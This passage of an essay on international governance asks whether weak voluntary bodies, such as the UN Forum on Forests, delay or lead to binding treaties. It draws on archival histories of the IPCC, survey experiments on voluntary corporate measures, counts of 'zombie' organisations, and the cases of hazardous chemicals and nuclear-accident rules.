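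The agencies compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy got its official experts, the White House got a reason not to act immediately, and supporters of a convention got a process that would draw in other governments. American officials also wanted to prevent Tolba from controlling the climate issue as he had the ozone issue, so they proposed that his organisation share the new panel with the World Meteorological Organization.

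The claim that the United States wanted delay is about half right. Part of the administration did, while another part backed the same proposal to help bring about a convention. Agrawala's dates support the delay motive to some extent. He shows that the decisive resolution passed in June 1987, a year before the hot American summer and the large Toronto climate conference to which many accounts link the IPCC. The Americans responded to a request for a treaty by proposing to study the problem.

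The White House's position in 1986 comes close to the intent that makes a body a decoy. It is more doubtful that the panel was also empty, because its early mandate went beyond science, although it could not make policy. Malta wanted the panel to consider legal instruments and elements for a future climate convention, and the panel gave this task to its working group on policy responses, which an American official chaired.

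The delay was short, whatever the White House had hoped for. The panel first met in November 1988 and published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate, which he considered key to the signing. Ripert was well placed to judge, but his recollection cannot show how the talks would have gone without the panel.

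The alternatives to the panel were not promising in 1985. Agrawala thought climate science was by then at least as strong as ozone science had been when governments signed the Vienna Convention. But a coalition of influential governments had pushed for the ozone treaty, and none existed for the climate, where serious measures would affect the energy supply of whole economies. An earlier advisory group of six scientists was unlikely to create such a coalition, because it had no money and no duty to report to governments. The panel may have delayed a climate treaty, but no government was yet ready to sign one.

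The attempt to delay probably failed because of the panel's influence on officials. Governments had to nominate experts, review drafts and approve summaries line by line, which taught their own staff the subject. Officials learn much less in a forum where governments only exchange statements. But line-by-line approval also made the panel's summaries look politically negotiated, which has sometimes damaged their credibility.

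### Which papers survive

Agrawala worked for one of the IPCC's working groups in 1994 and 1995, so he was not a complete outsider. For the agencies' positions he relied partly on a history co-written by Alan Hecht, who had helped to draft one of the American proposals for the panel. Agrawala described the negotiations over the panel's exact form as still "shrouded in mystery". So even in this unusually well-studied case, much of the evidence of intent comes from participants' memories, years later, of a project that had turned out well.

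The tobacco archive has different gaps. Of the 119 company documents Weishaar and colleagues used, 84 came from BAT and 28 from Philip Morris, and none came from Japan Tobacco, the third partner in Cerberus. Their study covers BAT most fully, partly because more of its papers were available. The companies also withheld much of the legal advice they had commissioned on trade rules, because American law protects communication between lawyers and clients.

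Some of the surviving documents were written to sell the writer's own work. Consultants proposed campaigns to BAT and Philip Morris that they hoped to be paid for, and employees told their superiors that a tactic was working. These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they probably exaggerate what the companies achieved.

It is also hard to say how typical the tobacco companies were. They sold a deadly product, and the treaty aimed directly at their sales, so they had stronger reasons to deceive than a foreign ministry has in most environmental talks. But other industries may have made similar plans and never had to hand over their files. Historians who study governments mostly have to wait until archives open. Britain generally releases its files after about twenty years, and American diplomatic records often take thirty or more, so the American papers on the forest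 talks of 2000 may not open before the 2030s.

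## Survey experiments: do voluntary measures weaken demand for binding rules?

Even a complete archive would show only what the founders of an institution wanted. For a decoy to work, the people who want binding rules must also press less hard for them once it exists, and researchers can test that with survey experiments. They randomly choose which respondents read about a voluntary measure, then ask everybody whether the government should pass a law. In a large sample, the two groups will be much alike apart from what they read, so a clear gap between their answers is probably due to the text. Historians of the forest talks have no such comparison because they cannot observe what would have happened if no forest forum had been created in 2000.

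The experiments are nearly all about companies and domestic laws, and their results conflict.

### When every company joins

The strongest evidence that voluntary measures reduce demand for law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an American study of six environmental issues. Each respondent read about a problem and a strict remedy, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, along with one argument for the remedy and one against. They then said whether the government should adopt it. Next, they imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step, and answered again. In one version, all tuna companies agreed to stay out of 40 percent of the waters where bluefin live. Other versions lowered the figure to 20 percent, had only half of the companies agree, or did both. Everyone then answered a third time, with participation switched from all companies to half, or from half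 to all.

The detailed figures come from *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The samples included government officials, people who had signed an online climate petition, and supporters of the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. The table gives the change in average support for the strict remedy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each respondent in these groups answered on three issues, and the ranges show how the result varied between the first, second and third.

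| Group (number of people) | All companies, ambitious step | All companies, modest step | Half of companies, ambitious step | Half of companies, modest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters (2,374) | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers (1,722) | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials (923) | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

The 20-point drop is large, and surprising among committed environmentalists, who should have been the hardest to satisfy. In a separate sample of 1,708 American adults, programmes covering the whole industry also reduced support more than those covering half of it.

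In October 2016 the researchers asked 608 other officials about several levels of participation. The share of officials who wanted regulation fell by 2 percentage points when half of the companies joined, by 3 points when 75 percent joined, by 6 when 95 percent joined, and by 11, nearly twice as much, when all of them joined.

The contrast between half an industry and a whole one is probably a little exaggerated, because someone who has just imagined every company taking part will find half of them unimpressive. In the first scenario that each person saw on the first issue, a half-industry programme reduced support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters and by 4 among officials. The abstract of a 2017 working-paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. The published abstract reports that the effects were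 strongest when all companies joined, which fits these numbers better.

Asking people the same question repeatedly might also prompt them to change their answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in March 2018 with two further experiments, on neonicotinoid insecticides (which can harm bees) and on tuna, with about 2,000 people each. Some participants answered only once, either after reading about a voluntary step or without reading about one. The effects were much the same.

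### Were the respondents fooled?

Support can fall without anyone having been misled. If tuna fleets actually stay out of 40 percent of the fish's range, a ban would achieve less, and a sensible person may want it less. A better test is whether people can tell an ambitious step from a modest one.

Activists distinguished to some extent between ambitious and modest steps. When all companies took part, an ambitious step reduced activists' support by 4 to 8 points more than a modest one did. For officials the difference was 1 to 4 points. The general public did not distinguish between the two, even though some of the modest steps were very small. On insecticides, for instance, manufacturers offered farmers free training in safe use, which Malhotra and colleagues thought went only slightly beyond what American rules already required. A modest step on cars was a minimum of 40 miles per gallon,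 close to the average that the existing standard would require anyway.

This is roughly what Edelman's theory of symbolic politics would predict, and it is probably the best experimental support for the idea that a weak institution can reassure the public.

But respondents were told to suppose that companies would take these steps. They did not have to judge whether a promise was sincere, and the text did not include a campaigner calling it worthless. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a small measure they believe in, and none of the options was an institution that does nothing.

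### A replication that found almost nothing

*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments that used real companies and marketing material instead of imaginary scenarios. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for corporate responsibility. More than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the American population, took part.

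In one of these experiments, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a law that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. Some also learned either that Coca-Cola supported the law or that it opposed the law. Both statements were true because the company had taken different positions in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morals and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and did not make the company noticeably better at persuading people for or against it.

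Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose insecticides, an unfamiliar subject on which Malhotra's team had found some of their largest effects. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among these participants than among people who had not read about Walmart. It rose by about 5 points when the same people answered before and after reading.

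Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so wanted regulation less. They also thought Walmart was less likely to fight a new law, and people who thought that wanted regulation more. These tendencies largely cancelled out. It seems plausible that voluntary measures work this way in general, though the data show only that these beliefs were correlated with support for regulation.

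Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of voluntary measures that involve an entire industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

It is hard to say why the effect shrank so much. Kim had worked as a research assistant on the original study, so unfamiliarity with its methods probably isn't the reason. Perhaps the public had changed. By 2023 corporate green pledges were constantly in the news, and people who already assume that companies make such promises learn little from another one. If so, voluntary measures are most reassuring when they are new.

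Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, had also found earlier that announced changes by companies could raise support for legislation, depending on people's political orientation. Kim and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as showing a moderate increase in support after individual firms made commitments, particularly among conservatives. Conservatives who distrust regulation may take a company's action as a sign that the problem is real and the cost is bearable.

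### Swiss voters and the UN's voluntary principles

The Swiss experiments are the closest to the international case, because Swiss voters had to decide on a binding law. In November 2020 they voted on a popular initiative that would have made Swiss companies liable in Swiss courts for environmental damage and human rights abuses abroad. Business associations and most leading politicians opposed it.

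*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), by Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer, reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Reading about companies' self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

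A second experiment used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the voluntary text that the United States and Britain cited in 2014 when they opposed a treaty on multinational companies. Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer (2022), in *Public Demand for Extraterritorial Environmental and Social Public Goods Provision*, surveyed 3,010 voters before the referendum and told some of them what the Principles contain. This information increased support for regulation on average and reduced it only among voters who cared little about social and environmental problems.

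So a text that governments had used as an argument against a treaty increased Swiss voters' support for a law. This is probably because the Principles urge states to oversee their companies, which reminds readers of something their government ought to be doing. A company pledge, or a forum that announces it is handling the matter, contains no such reminder. The result is good evidence against assuming that every non-binding text weakens demand for binding rules. However, the respondents were judging a Swiss law and might have been less supportive of a treaty.

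The referendum itself was a rough test of a substitute. Early polls had suggested a landslide for the initiative, and parliament responded with a milder law, without a liability clause, that would take effect if the initiative failed. According to Rudolph and colleagues, this was meant to weaken support for the initiative by changing what voters would get without it. The initiative won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons, so the milder law took effect.

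Nobody can say how much of the lost support came from the milder law and how much from the campaign against the initiative. The substitute was also a binding law, far from an empty one. Still, the result shows why small effects can matter. Losing a few points makes little difference when 80 percent of people want a rule, but it can decide a close vote.

### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the studies tested different levels of industry coverage. Support for binding rules fell most when an entire industry took part in voluntary measures, while the Coca-Cola and Walmart experiments each concerned one company. If one retailer improves and its competitors don't, a law could obviously still change what the competitors do. But coverage cannot explain why Kim and colleagues found almost no effect when they repeated the whole-industry test.

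Credibility may explain more, since respondents reacted strongly when they had to assume that companies would keep their word, but not when they read actual marketing material, which they could doubt. The Swiss finding on credible initiatives is consistent with this explanation.

News of a voluntary measure can also draw attention to the problem it addresses. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, respondents had already read about dying bees or vanishing tuna when they gave their first answer. Their baseline answers therefore already reflected any alarm, and the voluntary measure could only reassure them. In real life, many people first hear of a problem when somebody announces a measure against it, so the announcement could alarm as many people as it reassures.

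Prior beliefs seem to matter too. In *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, Kolcava and Bernauer (2021) surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults but did not run an experiment. People who thought companies and the state generally help each other were more supportive of self-regulation. Those who thought one side obstructs the other preferred to leave the job to only one of them. A voluntary measure should displace demand for law mostly among people who see the two as alternatives.

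Two related experiments suggest that the feeling of progress itself reduces demand for binding rules. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Seth Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked some of them to list the ways they had saved energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. These people were then less willing to support a higher carbon tax, even though no company or government had promised them anything. The effect was larger for those who had done more. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that support for the tax fell when people could instead choose a much less effective scheme that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The drop disappeared when people learned how little the scheme would achieve and that the tax would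 cost less than they feared.

International institutions score very differently on coverage than on credibility. A UN forum that includes every member state has complete coverage but little credibility with anyone who reads its mandate. If the public reacts to states as American officials reacted to companies, universal membership could reassure people more than anything in the mandate, and a forum that one large country boycotts would reassure them much less.

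### What if everyone can see that the body is hollow?

These findings fit poorly with the theory of decoys. If measures reduce demand for law only when they are credible, an institution that people recognise as hollow may not reduce it at all. A government that wanted to prevent a treaty would do better to offer something with real content, such as published targets or outside inspection, but then the institution would no longer be empty and the public would have gained something from it.

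In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, the Swiss researchers Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 voters to choose repeatedly between pairs of schemes that combined voluntary action with state oversight of pesticides or the climate effects of finance. People preferred schemes with monitoring, transparency and a provision for new legislation if the voluntary part failed. They also liked schemes that gave outside groups a say, but held parliament somewhat less responsible for the outcome of those schemes. A government could therefore avoid some blame by setting up a broad forum, even if demand for binding rules stayed the same.

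A decoy could still work on people who don't look closely, who may be most of the public. Critics would then try to expose it, and Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested what effect that has. He randomly divided 2,112 Swiss adults into groups. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary efforts by retailers to cut plastic packaging, or by car importers to sell more electric vehicles. Another group read the same material followed by an accusation of greenwashing (presenting a business as greener than it is).

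The accusation made people think the voluntary efforts were less effective and made them less inclined to believe that companies profit from protecting the environment, but it hardly raised their demand for legislation. Kolcava suggests that many people already had firm opinions on these subjects. About 88 percent of respondents had put plastic waste or car emissions among the three most important environmental issues in Swiss politics. People on the political right, whose prior views the accusation contradicted most, were the most likely to become more supportive of new laws.

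Campaigners who expose a hollow institution may therefore convince people that it is useless without making them want a treaty. One possible explanation is that exposure is a weak way to build support for a treaty. Another is that the voluntary measure had barely reduced that support, so exposure had little to restore. The second explanation would count against the theory that hollow measures forestall treaties by weakening public demand for them.

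### From survey answers to negotiations

All of this evidence is about attitudes people stated, usually minutes after reading a short text. A headline about a new forum would compete with other news, and its effect might fade within days. But an institution that meets every year can repeat its message for decades, which no experiment has reproduced.

The respondents also do not decide on treaties. Three quarters of the 923 officials in the American study worked in local government, for example as council members or mayors, and only about 9 percent of those invited completed the survey. A diplomat knows far more about an institution's mandate than a mayor knows about tuna quotas. A treaty campaign depends less on average opinion than on whether a few organisations keep working on it, as in the economic models of deterred campaigns. Kim and colleagues say their results do not show whether voluntary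 efforts divert activists from seeking regulation or help companies that lobby regulators directly.

States differ from companies in ways that could push the results in either direction. People may trust their own government's promises more than Walmart's. They may also care less about a treaty than about a ban whose effects they can picture.

No published experiment up to October 2026 appears to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments or international AI summits reduce support for binding AI rules. No one has run the most useful test of the decoy theory either, though it would be cheap. Researchers could tell one group that governments have created a permanent forum on some problem, tell a second group the same thing and also what the forum's mandate leaves out, and tell a third group nothing about the forum. They could then ask all three groups how much they want a treaty.

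## Comparisons across many institutions

The forest forum shows that empty institutions exist, but nobody has counted them, and nobody knows how often a voluntary arrangement later becomes binding. The closest available counts are of organisations that stopped working and of treaties that changed nothing. Both are useful, but neither directly measures how common empty institutions are.

### Alive, dead or "zombie"

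Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, followed seventy international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Each had a secretariat, more than two member states, and the aim of at least free trade among its members. Gray classified each organisation every year, counting it as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard directory, left it out or listed it as inactive.

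For the rest, Gray compared the members' trade with the prediction of a "gravity model", which estimates how much two countries should trade based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border. She called an organisation a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and alive if its members met at least once and traded at least as much as predicted.

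Organisations were alive in about 52 percent of all the yearly observations, zombies in 38 percent and dead in 10 percent. The shares are based on yearly observations because an organisation can change category. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, became a zombie in 1994 and came back to life in 2013, after its members started meeting again.

The 38 percent is a rough figure. A gravity model describes average trade, so many pairs of countries will always fall below its prediction, whatever their organisations do. Measuring trade also leaves out what an organisation achieves in other areas. The West African community ECOWAS never did much to free trade, but it moved into security in 1990 and now has what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

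A zombie institution is also not necessarily empty, because its mandate may give it real powers. Gray coded every organisation as alive in its founding year, so her data could not be used to identify one that was empty from the start. An empty institution can also be very busy. Judged by its number of meetings, the Commission on Sustainable Development would have appeared to be functioning well.

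Gray herself attributes zombies to staffing. She measured how unattractive a secretariat's city was by the hardship pay the US State Department gives employees there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 percent in Freetown. Organisations in less attractive cities, and those whose officials had little freedom to make policy, were more likely to be zombies. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when governments chose it. The city later became poor and violent, and good applicants stayed away. If this is typical, many organisations decline for reasons their founders neither wanted nor foresaw.

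Gray doubts that states design organisations to fail, since they "would hardly take the trouble" to rent a building and hire staff for one. Her objection to careless talk of decoys is fair, but she assumes that governments gain only when an organisation achieves its stated goal, whereas Dimitrov argues that they gain from its existence. Gray also argues that no state is obliged to create an organisation, while Dimitrov thinks that a norm in environmental diplomacy comes close to obliging states to do so.

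Gray ran one rough statistical test of intent. Governments that disagree should be more likely to build something useless, so she checked whether organisations whose members voted differently in the UN were more often zombies. She found no statistically significant relationship. But UN votes reflect foreign policy in general, and two governments can vote alike on most subjects and still want opposite things from a trade organisation.

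Counts of closed organisations are even weaker evidence of founders' motives. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815, or 39 percent, no longer exist. This is much higher than Gray's 10 percent because it includes every closure over two centuries. Her article *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause, and the founders of an organisation destroyed by war may have been serious about its work.

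### Problems without a treaty

Researchers rarely count missing treaties because these have no text, date or list of parties, and leave no record unless somebody tried to write them. The list would also have no clear limit, since it could include any subject on which states have no treaty, such as street litter.

*International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) proposed criteria for which missing treaties count as nonregimes. At least three countries must have a national policy on the problem, with no multilateral agreement coordinating those policies. A treaty must also have been possible, meaning that states have something to gain from cooperating and at least one other condition favours a treaty, such as public demand or the support of the most powerful state.

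They then looked at six such problems. The table gives the position in 2007, along with the obstacles they tentatively suggested.

| Problem | Progress towards a treaty | What existed instead | Suggested obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition policy | Stuck | A network of 84 competition authorities | American and European rules have different aims |
| Information privacy | Stuck, perhaps abandoned | The "Safe Harbor" arrangement between the US and the EU | Different ideas of privacy, costs to firms |
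| Forests | Stuck | The UN Forum on Forests | American opposition, unequal costs, little proof of cross-border harm |
| Coral reefs | Never tried | The International Coral Reef Initiative | Little proof of cross-border harm |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Stuck | Parallel American and Soviet pledges of 1991 | Need for elaborate verification, two reluctant powers |
| Small arms | Stuck | A UN Programme of Action from 2001 | Arms exports, use of arms supplies in foreign policy |

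Such a list is meant to give research on treaties a control group. Most studies had looked only at treaties that states concluded and searched for what they had in common. Networks of experts appeared in many successful negotiations, so scholars concluded that they were critical. But expert networks were just as active on the issue of coral reefs, and no government proposed negotiations on it.

Some voluntary arrangement existed in all six cases. The list is therefore less useful for judging decoys, because it includes no problem on which governments created nothing. The list also shows how little one can infer from a weak body and a missing treaty. The coral reef initiative neither makes nor funds policy, so it is empty by definition, but no interest group was fighting a treaty on reefs. Its members preferred an informal network to the work of setting up an organisation.

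One of the six changed in 2013, when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms among other weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took it to a vote in the Assembly. The voluntary programme of 2001 evidently did not prevent a treaty, though it may have delayed one.

### Who follows voluntary texts over time?

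No published dataset appears to list voluntary declarations and codes across many subjects and track what became of each. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, says that most scholars study formal legal instruments, partly because these record what states agreed to and when. The largest collection in the field, the International Environmental Agreements Database, covers treaties.

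Researchers sometimes follow a single voluntary text. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examines a 2010 code meant to stop rich countries from draining poor ones of doctors and nurses. Interviewers asked informed people in four rich countries about the code after eleven months and again after four years. Both times, most said it had caused no significant change in policy or regulation. But four years is a short time, and the voluntary scheme for hazardous chemicals took nine to become a treaty.

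### Hazardous chemicals: nine years from voluntary to binding

In the 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries that could not test them. FAO adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme followed with guidelines on chemicals in 1987. In 1989, both organizations added a procedure called prior informed consent.

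When governments banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons, it could go on a common list. Every participating country then received a document on the chemical's dangers and decided whether to allow imports, but none had to ban anything. The secretariat circulated the decisions, and exporting countries were supposed to make sure their companies respected them.

The voluntary scheme gave named officials decisions to make about named chemicals, so it was not empty. It also let governments discover practical problems, such as importing countries that answered late or never. David Victor, who studied the scheme in 1998, argued that it helped that the scheme was voluntary, because governments could learn by doing before they wrote binding rules.

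Several things pushed the procedure towards a treaty. Developing countries wanted one because they suffered most of the poisonings and could not police foreign exporters. The 1992 Rio summit called for a binding instrument by 2000. The European Community had by then made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters, who had little reason to want their competitors exempt. The chemical industry found a uniform procedure more tolerable than the export bans some campaigners demanded.

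Governments began negotiating the Rotterdam Convention in 1996 and adopted it in September 1998. States kept using a voluntary version until the convention entered into force in 2004.

The change was fairly easy because exporters already knew the procedure and the treaty still let every country import what it liked. The harder disputes came afterwards, because adding a chemical to the list requires consensus. A few governments have used this rule for years to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, even though listing would not prohibit trade in it.

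### Nuclear accidents: five months after Chernobyl

Governments moved much faster on nuclear accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued two sets of voluntary guidelines for states, one in 1984 on mutual assistance in an emergency and another in 1985 on reporting accidents that could affect other countries.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. In May the IAEA's board called for binding agreements. That summer, experts used existing guidelines to draft two conventions in about four weeks. Governments adopted them on 26 September, and the convention on notification was in force by the end of October.

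The accident was the main cause. There is no sign that governments were about to make the guidelines binding in early 1986. The guidelines sped up the drafting, which probably mattered because public attention to a disaster doesn't last. The Soviet government also had reason to repair its reputation, and Mikhail Gorbachev called for an early warning system in May.

As with chemicals, the new duty was light. A state must report an accident that could harm another country, but it makes the first judgement about whether the accident could do so. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. Most governments could easily accept the duty, since a country that has had an accident would usually rather tell its neighbours itself than have them find out another way.

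Both cases are good evidence that voluntary rules can precede binding ones without preventing them. They are weaker evidence about forums like the one on forests, because the voluntary texts already set out what governments should do and the treaties mostly made those actions compulsory. A body that only holds discussions leaves far more for a treaty to settle.

### Binding treaties can be empty too

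The argument about decoys depends on the assumption that a treaty would have been worth having. Several researchers doubt this, and if they are right, a decoy that prevents a treaty may do very little harm.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states usually obey their treaties, but argued that this is little evidence that the treaties work. States often write treaties that require hardly more than they would have done anyway. If a country's emissions are about to fall by 10 percent because its old factories are closing, it can sign a treaty demanding a 10 percent cut and comply perfectly. This would also explain why most environmental treaties don't need penalties.

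Scholars of environmental treaties have largely accepted the point and changed what they measure. Mitchell and colleagues describe how researchers now compare a state's behaviour with an estimate of what it would have done without the treaty. One approach places the result on a scale that runs from no effect to the best outcome the members could have achieved together:

effectiveness = (emissions without the treaty − actual emissions) ÷ (emissions without the treaty − best achievable emissions)

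Suppose emissions would have been 100 without a treaty, the best achievable level is 40, and the actual level is 85. The treaty scores 0.25, because it achieved 15 of the possible 60 units of reduction. The score depends on the 100, which nobody can observe. Reluctant states therefore provide better evidence than enthusiastic ones, which would probably have cut their emissions anyway. Under the fur seal treaty of 1911, Russia and the United States paid Japan and Canada to stop their seal hunts completely. Neither Japan nor Canada had an obvious reason to stop without the payments. Downs and colleagues were right that compliance proves little, but their argument doesn't show that most treaties are shallow.

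*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) argued that governments often ratify human rights treaties as "window dressing", and that repression sometimes gets worse afterwards. If so, a binding treaty could serve as a decoy just as well as a powerless forum. But the article, which used data on repression from 1976 to 1999, also found that links to international civil society improved governments' actual practices. This helps explain how an insincere signature can still matter, since activists can cite it against the government.

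The apparent worsening may also be partly an illusion. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors have become stricter and better informed, so the same conduct now earns a worse rating. When he adjusted for this, the record looked considerably better. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* replies more generally to the legal scholar Eric Posner, a prominent sceptic. It accepts much of his account of poor compliance and enforcement but denies that this makes the law useless.

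In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues made the broadest case against treaties, using methods from medical research. They searched about 24,000 records, as Nautilus reported, and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. Their published protocol set out the main comparisons in advance, which made it harder to hunt for striking results afterwards.

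Summarising the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall. In these fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

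That claim is too strong, because a treaty with no average effect can still have large effects in a few countries. Mitchell and colleagues report that case studies often find treaties at least moderately effective where statistical studies find little. Effects are also hard to estimate for the most widely ratified treaties, because there are few non-members to compare with. Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour, but every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

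They found that studies reported larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which is some evidence against the view that legal force is what matters. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. If so, a serious voluntary agreement might achieve much of the same effect. The timing could also mean that governments sign when they are already about to change, the problem Downs and colleagues described.

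### A comparison that would give a rate

Scholars picked the forest forum and the chemicals scheme because of their outcomes. No treaty followed the forum, while one did follow the scheme. Adding more cases chosen this way would not show how often voluntary bodies lead to treaties. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose cases before looking at how they ended.

Dimitrov and colleagues suggested the basic tools in 2007. Researchers would list the problems on which a treaty was possible, then use a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. For every year in which a problem still has no treaty, the model estimates the chance that it gets one. Problems that never get a treaty stay in the data.

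For decoys, the best starting point would be treaty talks that failed. Some failures led to a permanent body and others did not. Researchers could add up the years that each group then waited and count the treaties that eventually followed. These invented figures show what could go wrong:

| | Body created after talks failed | No body created |
|---|---|---|
| A great power opposes the treaty | 2 treaties in 200 years (1% a year) | 1 treaty in 100 years (1% a year) |
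| No great power opposes it | 5 treaties in 100 years (5% a year) | 10 treaties in 200 years (5% a year) |
| All problems | 7 treaties in 300 years (2.3% a year) | 11 treaties in 300 years (3.7% a year) |

The rows above the bottom one show that bodies make no difference to treaties in this example. The bottom row makes them appear to prevent treaties because governments created them more often where a great power opposed a treaty, and treaties were rare there in any case. A comparison using real data would need to account for that opposition and for other influences, such as public concern and the cost of the treaty. Researchers would also have to code each body's mandate without knowing the outcome, and leave out treaties that required nothing new.

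The biggest difficulty may be finding enough problems for which governments created no institution after talks failed. If governments nearly always create one, few such cases will exist. Researchers could still compare institutions with strong and weak mandates, but that would show whether a stronger institution is better than a weaker one, not whether a weak one is worse than none.

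## Signs that tell a decoy from a first step

Nobody knows how often weak bodies lead to treaties, so we have to judge each body by who proposed it, what its text says, and what governments have done with it since. There appears to be no published checklist for this. The signs below are drawn from the cases in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on a large number of bodies. Several are based on Dimitrov's ideas, especially that governments use an empty body as an excuse, but the counter-evidence and the weights are not his.

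### Somebody has to want binding rules

A body can be a decoy only if there is current demand for binding rules on its subject, because otherwise there is no treaty to forestall. The coral reef initiative makes no policy and no treaty followed it, but no government had proposed one, so it would not be a decoy even if it showed every other sign on the list.

Evidence of demand for a treaty, such as a government's formal proposal to negotiate or a draft that still contains a treaty option, should date from before the body was created. The forest talks clearly meet this standard, because Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates were still arguing about a binding instrument on the last night.

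The chemicals procedure is a less clear case. When FAO adopted its voluntary pesticide code in 1985, governments mostly argued about a stronger voluntary clause, not about a treaty. Some wanted binding controls, but in the national laws of exporting countries. In a conference debate recorded in FAO's *Major Trends and Policies in Food and Agriculture* (1987), Brazil quoted a UN commission's view that industrialised countries "must tighten controls on pesticide exports". The call for a binding international instrument came at Rio in 1992. The code's founders therefore had less to forestall than the forest negotiators did, so it is easier to clear them of suspicion.

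### Signs of a decoy

| Sign | What to look for | What would count against it | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty opponents proposed the body | Who tabled the idea, and what they said about a treaty in the same talks | Treaty supporters wanted the body too | Intent |
| Negotiators deleted powers, targets or reporting | Successive drafts, and who asked for each cut | Supporters made the cut, nobody would pay, or the text came back later | Emptiness, and intent if opponents made the cut |
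| The text avoids or defers negotiation | Verbs such as "consider", and a missing date or next step | A deadline that governments then kept | Emptiness, and weakly intent |
| States cite the body to block stronger proposals | Speeches and explanations of vote over several years | The same states gave other convincing reasons, or objected just as firmly before the body existed | Forestalling, and intent if the founders do it |
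| Outputs repeat themselves | Decisions from sessions several years apart | New decisions that name tasks, amounts or substances | Emptiness |
| The mandate never grows | Every revision of the founding text | New powers, as opposed to new topics | Emptiness |
| Demand for a treaty falls afterwards | Proposals, votes and campaign activity before and after | Demand was already falling, or fell equally where no body existed | Forestalling |

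A government's position can change, so what matters is the position it held when it proposed the body. The United States first proposed a forest convention and later led the opposition to it. A government can also be divided, as American agencies were in 1986 when they proposed what became the climate panel.

An institution can be a first step even if a key power was deleted from its draft, as the pesticide code shows. An early draft required prior informed consent for exports of banned or severely restricted pesticides. According to the secretariat's account in FAO's *Major Trends and Policies in Food and Agriculture*, the drafters removed the clause because member countries' comments showed that they could not reach consensus on it. At the 1985 conference, a majority expressed deep concern about the missing clause but accepted the code to avoid delaying it. They asked FAO to consider the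 clause for the first revision, which most members wanted within two years.

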